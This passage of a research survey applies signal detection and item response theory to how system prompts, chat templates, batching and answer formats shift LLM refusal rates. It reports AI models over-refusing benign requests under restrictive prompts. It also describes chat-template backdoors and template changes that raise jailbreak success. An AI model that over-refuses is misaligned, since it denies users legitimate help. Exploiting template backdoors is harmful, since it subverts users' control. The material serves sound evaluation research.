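A neutral system prompt can serve as the reference. Suppose again that $\alpha_i=1$, $\theta_j=1$ and $\beta_i=0$, so the model refuses 73% of the time under the neutral prompt. A cautious prompt with $\gamma_f=-0.5$ raises this to 82%. If the cautious prompt has an extra effect on requests for malicious code, with $\tau_{if}=-0.5$, the model refuses those 88% of the time. A model unaffected by system prompts has $\delta_{jf}=-0.5$, which cancels $\gamma_f$, so it still refuses other requests 73% of the time.

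The design also works well for comparing system prompts. An evaluator can send the same items to the same models under every system prompt and sample several replies each time. The $\delta$ terms would then identify models that react unusually strongly or weakly to a prompt, and the $\tau$ terms would identify the requests that the prompt affects most.

The interpretation of $\gamma$ does not always carry over from languages to prompt formats. A translation should preserve meaning, so a general difference between languages is a nuisance when comparing models, or a weakness for developers to fix. But a cautious system prompt is meant to change behaviour, so $\gamma_f$ is the effect its author wanted. If the construct includes the instructions, $\gamma_f$ belongs with the model's terms in the first bracket, with its sign reversed. For a paraphrase or a change of layout, $\gamma_f$ can still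 be interpreted as it is for a translation.

The sparsity assumption is also harder to defend when a system prompt applies to every request. Zhang and colleagues' anchor selection failed in simulation once half of the items shifted in the same direction. Choosing anchors by their content before looking at any responses would be safer. A native speaker can confirm that a translated request keeps its meaning, but nobody can do the same for a request under two system prompts, although people could judge whether the new context makes the request legitimate.

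Wallin and Huang explain in *Differential Item Functioning* that when discriminations are equal, the difference between two items' shifts is the same wherever the analyst places the scale. An evaluator could therefore report without anchors that code requests shifted by 0.5 more than fraud requests, while not claiming to know which of the two had kept its meaning.

Chat templates are harder to fit into the equation because each model normally has its own. A single $\gamma_f$ makes sense only if every model receives the same template or the same kind of change, such as having its template removed.

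For any format, a fit that uses only harmful requests can't show whether a cautious system prompt made models better at recognising harm or more likely to refuse requests in general. The estimate of $\gamma_f$ could be $-0.5$ in either case. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to send harmless requests under the same system prompts.

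## System prompts: more refusal or better discrimination

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, uses refusals of both harmful and harmless requests to distinguish better recognition of harm from a greater readiness to refuse.

### Discriminability and criterion

Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $FA$, the false alarm rate, the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. Then

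$$d' = z(H)-z(FA), \qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(FA)\big].$$

Discriminability, $d'$, measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion, $c$, measures the model's reluctance to refuse, so a lower value means the model refuses more readily. Both measures are based on a picture in which each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and the model refuses when that evidence passes a threshold. Discriminability is the distance between the average evidence from harmful requests and the average from harmless ones, and the criterion is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between those averages.

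Solving for the rates gives $H=\Phi(d'/2-c)$ and $FA=\Phi(-d'/2-c)$. The table starts from typical values and changes one quantity at a time.

| | $d'$ | $c$ | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.36 | 0.553 | 73% | 4% |
| Lower criterion | 2.36 | 0.302 | 81% | 7% |
| Higher discriminability | 2.86 | 0.553 | 81% | 2% |

Refusals of harmful requests rise from 73% to 81% whether the criterion is lower or discriminability is higher, but refusals of harmless requests increase in the first case and decrease in the second.

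The criterion $c$ is measured from the midpoint between the average harmless and average harmful request, so its zero point depends on the requests in the test. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, warn that this rules out comparing criteria across benchmarks. Suppose the average harmless request has an evidence value of 0, the average harmful one has 2.36, and the model's threshold is 1.6, which makes $c$ 0.42. If the evaluator switches to trickier harmless requests with an average of 0.8, $c$ drops to 0.02, although the threshold hasn't moved. Comparing system prompts therefore requires using the same requests under each one.

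Dong and colleagues also provide evidence that the criterion and discriminability can move separately in language models. They studied whether models use tools at the right times, and changed some models' internal activations to make them more ready to act. The criterion moved both while the altered models were in use and after further training on their answers. That training did not significantly change discriminability, which the paper calls sensitivity. By contrast, Cacioli (2026) found in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed both quantities in a test of factual knowledge.

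### Thirteen models under 72 system prompts

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth applied this analysis to refusals. They used eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority. Answer prompts favour direct help, Refuse prompts favour preventing harm, Clarify prompts favour asking about unclear requests, and Evidence prompts warn against guessing. The other four concern safe alternatives, conflicting instructions, untrusted text, and tasks such as summarising harmful material.

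Each family has three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only names the priority, an explicit prompt states when the priority applies, and an explicit prompt with a fallback also states what to do in uncertain cases. Each combination of family and clarity level has three wordings, which makes 72 system prompts.

The ten open-weight models received 600 harmful requests (400 from HarmBench and 200 from XSTest) and 250 harmless ones from XSTest. XSTest contains safe requests that look dangerous, along with unsafe counterparts. Three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 XSTest requests because of the cost.

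Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled the three wordings and calculated $d'$ and $c$ for every combination of model, family and clarity, which gave 312 values of each. The table shows partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after excluding variation due to the other factors.

| Factor | Effect on $d'$ | Effect on $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
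| Clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The average criterion fell from 0.553 under Answer prompts to 0.302 under Refuse prompts (the values used in the first table), and it fell for all 13 models. Clearer prompts also lowered the criterion, from 0.506 for vague ones to 0.363 for those with a fallback, while average $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

Prompt family had a small effect on $d'$, which was highest under Answer prompts (2.46) and, among the reported averages, lowest under Evidence prompts (2.25). At a typical criterion, that difference corresponds to about three percentage points on harmful requests and one on harmless ones. The direction of such differences also varied between models.

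Partial eta squared can make the prompts' effect look larger than it is, because it leaves out the variation between models. The published test statistics imply that model identity accounts for about 91% of the variation in the criterion, prompt family for 2% and clarity for 1%. The remaining 6% combines noise and differences in how models react to particular prompts. The models' average criteria have a standard deviation of about 0.5, twice the gap between Answer and Refuse prompts. So these system prompts would rarely change which of two models refuses more readily, unless the two were already close.

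The prompts were fairly mild. Gupta and Tanwisuth illustrate the fallback level with an instruction to refuse whenever in doubt, but the Refuse prompts listed in their appendix don't include that instruction. Those prompts tell the model to ask a question when the intent is unclear, and one warns against refusing harmless analysis. The Answer prompts still tell the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. Blunter prompts would probably have moved the criterion further.

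An older study, *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024), provides similar evidence. It gave eight small models 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, written in pairs that shared a verb. Safety prompts shifted the models' internal representations of both kinds of question in a similar direction, towards refusal, but did not make the two kinds noticeably easier to separate.

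Their refusal rates allow a rough check. Without a system prompt, the model Vicuna refused 79% of the harmful questions and 1% of the harmless ones. With Llama 2's official safety prompt, it refused 95% and 8%. After the usual correction for small counts, $d'$ stays at about 3.0 while $c$ falls from 0.69 to −0.11, so the prompt changed almost nothing but the model's criterion for refusing.

For another model, Orca 2, refusals rose from 46% to 98% on harmful questions and from 0% to 4% on harmless ones, so $d'$ seems to increase from 2.5 to 3.7. But with no refusals in 100 harmless questions, the true refusal rate may have been very low, in which case the initial $d'$ was higher than 2.5. All these values are also approximate because Zheng and colleagues used different judges for harmful and harmless questions.

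### What a criterion shift means for invariance

Gupta and Tanwisuth don't discuss measurement invariance, and the following link to it is an inference from the formulas. In the factor model for yes/no responses, a language model with trait $\eta$ refuses a request with probability $\Phi(\lambda\eta-\tau)$. Suppose that all loadings $\lambda$ equal 1, that every harmful request has the threshold $\tau_H$, and that every harmless one has the higher threshold $\tau_S$. Then $z(H)=\eta-\tau_H$ and $z(FA)=\eta-\tau_S$, so

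$$d'=\tau_S-\tau_H, \qquad c=\frac{\tau_H+\tau_S}{2}-\eta.$$

If a system prompt raises the trait by 0.251 and leaves the thresholds alone, $c$ falls by 0.251 and $d'$ stays the same. This drop in $c$ matches the average difference in criterion between Answer and Refuse prompts. It would appear in a scalar invariance model as a higher tendency to refuse, although shifting all the thresholds by the same amount would look identical.

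$d'$ changes only if the gap between $\tau_S$ and $\tau_H$ changes. Harmful and harmless requests then move further apart or closer together for a model with the same trait level, which is differential item functioning by item type.

Such a change also affects the criterion. If a system prompt makes only the harmless requests look more suspicious and lowers $\tau_S$ by 0.4, then $d'$ falls by 0.4 and $c$ falls by 0.2. A lower criterion is therefore evidence of a pure trait shift only when $d'$ stays constant.

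The one-trait model is too simple to describe all 13 language models together, however. It implies the same $d'$ for every language model, but the averages ranged from 0.98 for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unequal loadings would allow $d'$ to vary, but only together with the criterion. The eight-benchmark analysis also found an imperfect trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which suggests at least one more trait.

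A natural extension gives each language model two traits, its willingness to refuse and its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. Researchers can fit this as a regression. *The role of individual differences in resistance to persuasion on memory*, a study of political advertisements, uses such a regression for memory tests. The intercept represents the criterion, the effect of item type represents $d'$, and anything that alters $d'$ appears as an interaction with item type. For refusals, an interaction between system prompt and item type could mean that the prompt improved the model's ability to recognise harm or that it changed how some of the requests work as test items, and refusal rates alone don't distinguish the two.

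### What pooled rates hide

Even a constant $d'$ doesn't show that individual requests work the same way under two system prompts. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 harmful requests 73% of the time, and a new prompt raises the overall rate to 81%. Every request could have risen to 81%, or 20 requests for malicious code could have risen to 100% and the other 80 to about 76%. The pooled rate, $d'$ and $c$ are the same in both cases, but in the second case the code requests show DIF.

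The harmful requests in the 13-model study include HarmBench's 100 copyright requests, which test a rather different trait from HarmBench's other requests. A system prompt about preventing harm might well affect refusals of weapons requests more than refusals to reproduce song lyrics.

Pooling can also make $d'$ appear to change. Suppose a model refuses half of the harmful requests 98% of the time, the other half 50% of the time, and all the harmless ones 4% of the time. A trait increase of 0.251 shifts every request by the same amount on the $z$ scale, but the calculated $d'$ falls from 2.39 to 2.32. The refusal rate for the first half of the harmful requests has little room to rise, so the pooled harmful rate grows more slowly on the $z$ scale than the harmless rate. This fall in $d'$ is too small to explain the whole difference between Answer and Evidence prompts, but it is a reason not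 to draw strong conclusions from small changes in $d'$.

This happens because the formulas assume that the distributions of evidence for harmful and harmless requests are equally wide. *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses* describes an alternative in which the widths differ. A single pair of refusal rates can't determine both widths, but testing each model with several system prompts gives several pairs. Gupta and Tanwisuth's data might therefore support an unequal-width analysis, though their published curves assume equal widths.

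A better solution is to model each request separately, as item response theory does. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, a study of human reasoning, extends signal detection in a similar way, by estimating how far each person and each item deviates from the average. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* calculates sensitivity and bias for each item to check whether a few items produce an effect. Doing the same for refusals would require a harmful and a harmless version of each request, as in the verb pairs that Zheng and colleagues wrote.

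### Small samples and uncertain labels

The 13 models answered only 28 requests in common, 20 harmless and 8 harmful. When Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on those requests, prompt family still affected the criterion (0.215) more than $d'$ (0.060). The figures for the ten open-weight models on all 850 requests were 0.360 and 0.063, so the larger effect on the criterion doesn't depend on the frontier models.

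Individual values of $d'$ for the frontier models are much less certain. A model that refuses all 8 harmful requests and none of the 20 harmless ones under every prompt in a family would have a $d'$ of about 5.2, after the correction for small counts. If it always answered one of the harmful requests, its $d'$ would fall to 3.9. The gap between GPT-6 Astra (3.14) and Claude Opus 5.5 (2.88) is much smaller than that drop.

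The labels came from Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the models under test. This judge saw only the response, not the request or the system prompt. Across three versions of its instructions, average agreement was 0.747 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One person then labelled 105 frontier-model responses and agreed with the final label on 69% of them (kappa 0.564). Most disagreements concerned "safe help", where a model withholds the dangerous part and offers something else. The published breakdown implies that the person and the judge agreed on whether a response was a refusal in 87% to 90% of cases.

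The definition of refusal matters more. The analysis counts clarifying questions and safe help as non-refusals, so a model that responds to a request for a weapon by asking about its purpose scores the same as one that supplies instructions. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, for a $d'$ of 2.49. If a Clarify prompt leads it to replace 15% of its refusals of harmful requests with questions, its refusal rate for those requests drops to 68% and its $d'$ to 2.11, though it may recognise harm as well as before. This rule could account for part of the difference in $d'$ between Clarify prompts (2.28) and Answer prompts (2.46).

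Across all the requests in the study, including a third benchmark on conflicting instructions, Clarify prompts raised the share of clarifications from 32% to 47%, and Refuse prompts raised the share of refusals from 16% to 21%. A refusal rate alone would miss much of this change in the kinds of response.

### Biology requests under four alternative prompts

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested stronger system prompt changes on a narrower subject. It has 141 requests for help with computational protein design, in 47 sets of three. Within each set, the task stays the same while the target changes from a benign human protein to one from a borderline pathogen, and then to a dual-use target, such as a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. The main test used one neutral system prompt for all 19 models.

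To check whether that prompt had influenced the results, they tested five models on 36 of the requests under four other conditions. The first had no system prompt. The second described the model as a senior researcher who exercises judgment about dual-use risks, and the third described the user as a credentialed researcher. The fourth told the model to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop harmful biological agents and to refuse when in doubt. Each model answered each request five times per condition, for 3,600 responses in all. The table gives the percentage refused, and the original prompt's results come from the main test.

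| Model | Original | None | Model as researcher | User as researcher | Refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 80.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.7 |

Under the restrictive prompt, Nova Pro rose from the bottom of the table to second place, above Sonnet 4.6, although the main text of *RefusalBench* describes the ranking of providers as preserved under all four prompts. The supplement includes this change and limits the claim to the extremes of the ranking. The data show that a gap of about 80 points between the two models disappeared, but they don't establish that Nova Pro is stricter under this prompt, because its six-point lead is within the margin of error.

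Much of Nova Pro's increase in refusals was indiscriminate. It refused in 156 of 180 trials, but only 120 trials involved borderline or dual-use targets, so it must have refused in at least 36 of the 60 trials with benign proteins (60%). Sonnet refused in 42% of the benign trials under the same prompt. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) likewise reports that system prompts emphasising safety increased refusals on three sets of ordinary harmless requests.

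The restrictive prompt barely changed how often the two Claude models refused. Both refused every borderline and dual-use request under every prompt, so only their refusals of benign requests could change. Most of their refusals were blocked responses from Anthropic's interface, which Weidener and colleagues suspect came from a filter outside the model. If so, the benchmark measures the model together with its filter. Gupta and Tanwisuth excluded the frontier models' empty blocked responses from scoring, so such a response counts as a refusal in one study and as missing data in the other.

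Describing the user as a credentialed researcher unexpectedly raised Sonnet's refusals of benign requests from 42% to 62%. But those percentages come from only 12 requests and their confidence intervals overlap, so two or three requests could account for the change.

The judging also creates some uncertainty, because the original panel of judges was unavailable and one replacement labelled 58% of the responses it saw as non-responsive, including long technical answers. With such responses counted as refusals, DeepSeek R1 refused 93% of the time without a system prompt and 77% under the restrictive one. After Weidener and colleagues excluded them, the figures were 15% and 31%, so the restrictive prompt appeared to increase refusals instead of reducing them. The change of judges also makes the original column less comparable with the others.

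Weidener and colleagues measure discrimination with Youden's J, the refusal rate for dual-use requests minus the rate for benign ones. Unlike $d'$, J depends on the criterion. With $d'$ fixed at 2.36, J is 0.76 when $c$ is 0 and 0.56 when $c$ is −1. In the main test, J fell from 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.23 for Opus 4.7 because refusals of benign requests rose from 33% to 77%. The extra refusals are a real problem for researchers, but the newer model may still separate the requests just as well. Both versions refused every dual-use request, so either a lower criterion or a lower $d'$ could explain the drop in J.

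### Checking one model's pattern of responses

Item-level tests of invariance normally need many models under each system prompt, but person-fit statistics need only one model if each item's difficulty and discrimination are already known from other models. Rivera and colleagues used these statistics in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* to find models that a system prompt had made unusually cautious.

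Take two requests that a model with a given trait should pass 90% and 20% of the time. Passing the easy one and failing the hard one has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The reverse has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. The total score is one pass in both cases, but the second pattern is suspicious. The statistic $l_z$ extends this to a whole test:

$$l=\sum_j\big[x_j\ln P_j+(1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\big], \qquad l_z=\frac{l-E(l)}{SD(l)}.$$

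Here $x_j$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $P_j$ is the probability of a pass at the model's estimated trait. $E(l)$ and $SD(l)$ are the mean and standard deviation of $l$ for responses that follow the item response model. A strongly negative $l_z$ means that the model's pattern of passes and failures is improbable given its estimated trait.

Rivera and colleagues used 196 direct requests from HarmBench. They used a system prompt to tell the model that it was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. In "uniform" runs, the instruction applied to every request. In "targeted" runs, it applied only to the type of harm on which the model was weakest, and in "triggered" runs, only when a certain phrase appeared. They flagged a run if its $l_z$ was below the values for 90% of the 171 models tested normally, which sets the false alarm rate at 10%. For a second test, they re-estimated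 the trait from 40 items and compared the result with the earlier estimate for that model.

| Caution applied to | Flagged by person-fit | Change in estimated trait |
|---|---|---|
| Every request | 35% of 31 runs | median +1.69 |
| Weakest type of harm, or trigger phrase only | 90% of 31 runs and 97% of 30 | +0.24 to +0.35 |

Selective caution distorts the pattern of responses, because a model passes difficult requests in one category while failing easier ones elsewhere. In terms of invariance, this corresponds to a system prompt that changes some items and not others. Uniform caution mostly leaves a pattern that a stricter model could have produced, so it appears as a change in the trait. The comparison with earlier estimates detected 84% of the uniform runs. Together the two tests detected 94% to 97% of runs of each kind, though combining them can only raise the false alarm rate.

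A trait increase of 1.69 is large. It raises a model's refusal rate from 50% to 84% on a request with a discrimination of 1. Moving from Answer to Refuse prompts in the 13-model study would raise the rate for such a request from 50% to only about 60%.

The wording of the cautious prompt mattered too. Person-fit flagged about a fifth of uniform runs when the prompt gave a plain instruction or assigned a persona, but 70% when it offered an incentive. Apparently a prompt meant to apply to every request can still affect some requests more than others. Each wording had only 10 or 11 runs, so the size of the difference between wordings is uncertain.

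An evaluator could quickly check person-fit before comparing a model's scores under two system prompts. A very low $l_z$ under the new prompt is a reason to read the individual replies before interpreting the total score. A normal $l_z$ is weaker evidence, because a model that refuses nearly everything has few failures, which makes an odd pattern hard to detect.

These experiments also used only harmful requests, so an increase of 1.69 could mean either that the models recognised harm better or that they refused more of everything. An instruction to be as cautious as possible makes the second explanation more likely. Testing the same system prompts with the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard would show which happened.

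## Chat templates, which change whenever the model changes

An evaluator can send the same system prompt to every model, but usually not the same chat template. The template is the text that software wraps around each message to mark who is speaking, including special tokens that don't occur in ordinary writing. Each developer designs its own template and trains its models on it. The table shows the same request in two made-up templates.

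| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | A marker that opens the system turn, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", a marker that ends the turn and a marker that opens the user's turn | A marker that opens the user's turn |
| Request | How do I pick a lock? | How do I pick a lock? |
| After the request | A marker that ends the turn and a marker that opens the assistant's turn | The plain word "Answer" and a colon |

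Family A's template adds a system prompt that the evaluator didn't write. Real templates differ in this way too. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which the Qwen 2.5 template inserts a sentence naming the model and its developer, while the Gemma 2 template has no system turn.

Hosted models hide the chat template from users. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing models against attacks, notes that users submit messages labelled by role and can't control how the provider joins them into one text. Experiments on templates therefore rely on open-weight models.

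### Why refusal can depend on the template

If safety training always uses one template, a model may learn to refuse harmful requests in that template but refuse them less reliably in others. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this inside six small models. A language model reads from left to right, so only the tokens after a request, which form the closing part of the template, can carry information about the whole request. When a request was harmful, the models' attention tended to shift from the request to those closing tokens.

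To test whether the shift mattered, the researchers replaced some of the internal values at the closing tokens with values from a harmless request of the same length. Doing this in a few parts of the network pushed the models strongly towards compliance, as estimated from their internal state just before the reply. Replacing values at the words of the request had much less effect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that internal states at the tokens opening the assistant's turn clearly separate harmful from harmless content in several model families, including Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss.

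These experiments locate the decision at the closing tokens, but they don't show that those particular tokens are necessary. The same information might accumulate at plain words in the same position. Testing this requires changing the template and counting refusals.

### A comparison of models is also a comparison of templates

Suppose model A refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests in its own template, and model B refuses 80% in B's. Some of the gap may come from the templates. In the item response equation for prompt formats, a test in native templates combines the model's trait $\theta_j$, its own reaction $\delta_{jn}$ to its native template $n$ and the general effect $\gamma_n$ of that template into one quantity:

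$$u_j=\theta_j+\delta_{jn}-\gamma_n.$$

More requests can't separate the three terms, because each model appears in only one template.

Whether this is a problem depends on the construct. A company choosing a chatbot will run each model in its native template, so it needs to know $u_j$. A researcher claiming that model A is more disposed to refuse, whatever the layout, needs more evidence.

Using one plain layout for every model makes the text identical, but that layout is closer to some models' training data than to others'. Suppose removing the chat template lowers model A's refusal rate from 90% to 60% and model B's from 80% to 70%. The ranking reverses, although neither model has changed. Testing with the common layout measures how well each model's safety training carries over to text it wasn't trained on, which is a different construct from its safety in normal use.

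Even the native template may have more than one version. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran an automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 HarmBench requests. It succeeded on 77% with Meta's recommended template and on 85% with the default in a popular software library. With only 100 requests, that gap could be chance, but leaving out the system message lowered the rate to 47%, a change too large to dismiss. Some templates also insert the current date, and *AdversariaLLM* warns that repeating a test later can therefore change its results.

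### Native, absent and altered templates

A better design tests each model in both its native template and a plain layout. Subtracting one result from the other cancels $\theta_j$ and leaves the effect of the template on that model. The ranking holds in both layouts if this effect is the same for every model. If the effect differs, model and template interact, and a ranking from one layout doesn't carry over to the other. Removing one part of the template at a time can show which part matters. Swapping templates between families is harder to interpret, because a model may process another family's markers as fragments of ordinary text.

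*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides data of this kind. The paper is about repairing models after harmful fine-tuning, but it also includes tests of the original models on 700 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered harmfully.

| Model | Minimal layout | Native template | Template representing an attacker's |
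|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.6 | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.7 | 2.4 | 49.9 |

Gemma was the safest of the three in the minimal layout and by far the least safe in the attacker's template. In native templates, Llama gave about 12 harmful answers and Gemma about 17, a difference too small to rank them.

The template effect also differed between models. On the normal-curve scale used for the criterion, moving from the minimal layout to the native template improved Llama by 1.2, Qwen by 0.8 and Gemma by 0.5. By comparison, the average shift between system prompts favouring answers and those favouring refusals was 0.25, though that was measured on other models and requests.

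Guo and colleagues conclude that testing a repaired model in only one template overstates its safety. After their own repair method, Llama 2 answered 2.4% of requests harmfully in its native template and 19.7% in the minimal layout. But the original Llama 2 answered 18.6% harmfully in the minimal layout, so the repair brought the model almost back to its original rate there. The other four methods left the rate in that layout between 22% and 42%.

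Attackers can also use templates. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) argues that users should care who wrote a template, because models give its instructions priority over the user's message. This priority can also improve safety. A template written for safety, combined with a matching system prompt, raised refusals of malicious requests by an average of 12.5% and caused no refusals on a harmless test set.

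Budathoki and colleagues tested three smaller models with parts of the template removed. They used 1,600 requests, five for each of 320 HarmBench behaviours. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of requests for which a judge found the model had complied.

| Layout during the test | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native template | 12.2 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
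| No markers for the start of the text or end of a turn | 16.4 | 15.7 | 32.4 |
| No role markers | 22.3 | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| Plain "Instruction" and "Response" headings | 35.4 | 17.8 | 33.9 |
| Request alone | 35.7 | 14.5 | 32.1 |

Llama and Gemma comply at almost the same rate in their native templates, but Llama complies more than twice as often when it receives the request alone. Qwen does worst when only its role markers are missing, even worse than with no template. An evaluator who gets one detail of a template wrong therefore can't assume that the error in the score is small.

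Sending the request alone also removes any default system prompt, so the last row mixes two changes. An extra condition that kept the system prompt as plain text would separate them. Earlier work suggests that the default prompt matters by itself. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found that removing it weakened the safety of Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral. In the Llama 3.1 experiment by Beyer and colleagues, removing it made the attack less successful. The results may differ because the default prompts said different things. Llama 2's is a safety prompt, which Peng and colleagues also used for Llama 3 because that model had no default.

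The 2024 study also shows that a template can change a model's safety score without changing how safe the model is. The original Llama 2, before any safety training, scored as safer with the chat template than with plain text because it repeated the template's system prompt, and the program that searched for refusal phrases counted the repeated text as refusals.

Stronger judges reduce that problem but leave another. Guo et al. and Budathoki et al. compared templates using only harmful requests, and their published rates pool those requests within each benchmark. As with system prompts, such rates don't show whether the model recognizes harm less well or is less ready to refuse, or whether a few kinds of request account for most of the loss.

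### Distillation with and without chat templates

The main experiment by Budathoki and colleagues varied the template during training, so it is only indirectly relevant to evaluating a finished model. But it helps explain why the template used in a test matters.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The researchers distilled the three models in the last table from larger members of the same families, using about 11,400 harmless instructions. They trained one version of each student on the instructions in its chat template and the other on the instructions in the plain layout with headings. They then ran the safety tests on all the students in their native templates. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

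| Model and benchmark | Before distillation | Distilled in plain layout | Distilled in chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

Training in the chat template did more damage in every row, even though the instructions were harmless. It also improved the students' ability to follow ordinary instructions more than plain training did.

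A simple explanation is that training in a layout mostly changes behaviour in that layout. The students distilled in plain text look safe in the table partly because the test used a different layout from their training. In the plain layout, their attack success rates on SORRY-Bench were 13 to 21 points higher than those of the undistilled models. On HarmBench, the rates were higher for Gemma and Qwen but slightly lower for Llama.

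The test layout can change which student looks safer. On HarmBench, Gemma's plain-trained student had the lower attack success rate in the native template (14.3% against 19.6%) but the higher one in the plain layout (34.8% against 27.6%).

Budathoki and colleagues' figures suggest that the damage comes more from the student and teacher both using the chat template than from either using it alone, although they attribute most of it to the student's template. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% when only the student used the chat template, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. Llama's rates on HarmBench followed the same pattern, at 13.4%, 11.4% and 39.8%.

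The researchers also examined the refusal direction, the axis in a model's internal activations along which harmful and harmless requests differ most on average. This direction was almost unchanged after distillation in plain text, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.97 to 0.99 (1 means identical), but the similarity was 0.53 to 0.75 after distillation in the chat template.

They then removed the direction from the chat-trained students and tested them on 40 harmful requests. Attack success rose from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen. It fell from 35% to 20% for Llama, but nine of Llama's 40 replies had become repetitive or off-topic, and the judge counted such replies as non-compliant. When they added the original direction to the plain-trained students, attack success on the same requests fell to 5% for Llama and zero for Gemma and Qwen.

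The direction influences refusal, but the interventions don't show that its rotation caused the damage. A more direct test would restore the original direction in the chat-trained students and check whether their refusals return. The test would also need to include harmless requests, because strengthening a refusal direction could make a model refuse those too.

### Request batching, a much smaller effect

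Batching is another setting that evaluators rarely see. Servers process several requests together to save time, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can occasionally change a word in the reply, even when the evaluator has turned off random sampling.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters locally and found that different batch conditions changed 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of capability labels. When Kadadekar read 63 candidate cases, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The rest were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the program misclassified. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate to about 0.16%.

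The excess of safety changes also disappeared in a larger test of 15 models, where safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Safety labels changed at rates from zero to 2.39% across models. To check the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 unstable cases from the local test. Standard server software changed 22 labels, and software that keeps the arithmetic the same at every batch size changed none.

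The wording of replies is much less stable than the labels. *AdversariaLLM* found that, with a standard batching method, Llama 3.1 8B exactly reproduced its single-request reply in 19% of cases. A corrected method raised this to 71%.

Replacing the native template with plain headings raised attack success on HarmBench by 6 to 23 percentage points, so it must have changed at least that share of the labels, or 25 to 93 labels on a benchmark of 400 requests. On the same benchmark, batching would change about two labels at the uncorrected rate from the local test and less than one at the corrected rate, and changes in opposite directions would partly cancel in the total. Batching could still decide a near tie between two models, or affect a test of a single item that only a few models have answered.

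## Multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same safety questions

Evaluators can't see a hosted model's chat template, but they do choose the answer format. Many safety tests list possible answers and score the letter the model picks, although chatbot users rarely supply such a list. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tests the same models on the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form to find out how much the format matters.

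The study used 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. Five models answered both versions of each question twice, once directly and once through a pipeline that splits a task into parts, which gave 4,400 answers. A program extracted the letters from the multiple-choice answers, and a Google Gemini model graded the open-ended ones.

Three of the five question sets concern safety. BBQ contains questions about short passages that invite a stereotype. In the sycophancy test, the user states an opinion and then asks for the model's. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions. The other two sets are controls, one on facts about AI and one on general knowledge, taken from MMLU. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers, with item counts that fit the published percentages.

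| Question set | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ | 60 | 83.0 | 99.2 | +16.2 |
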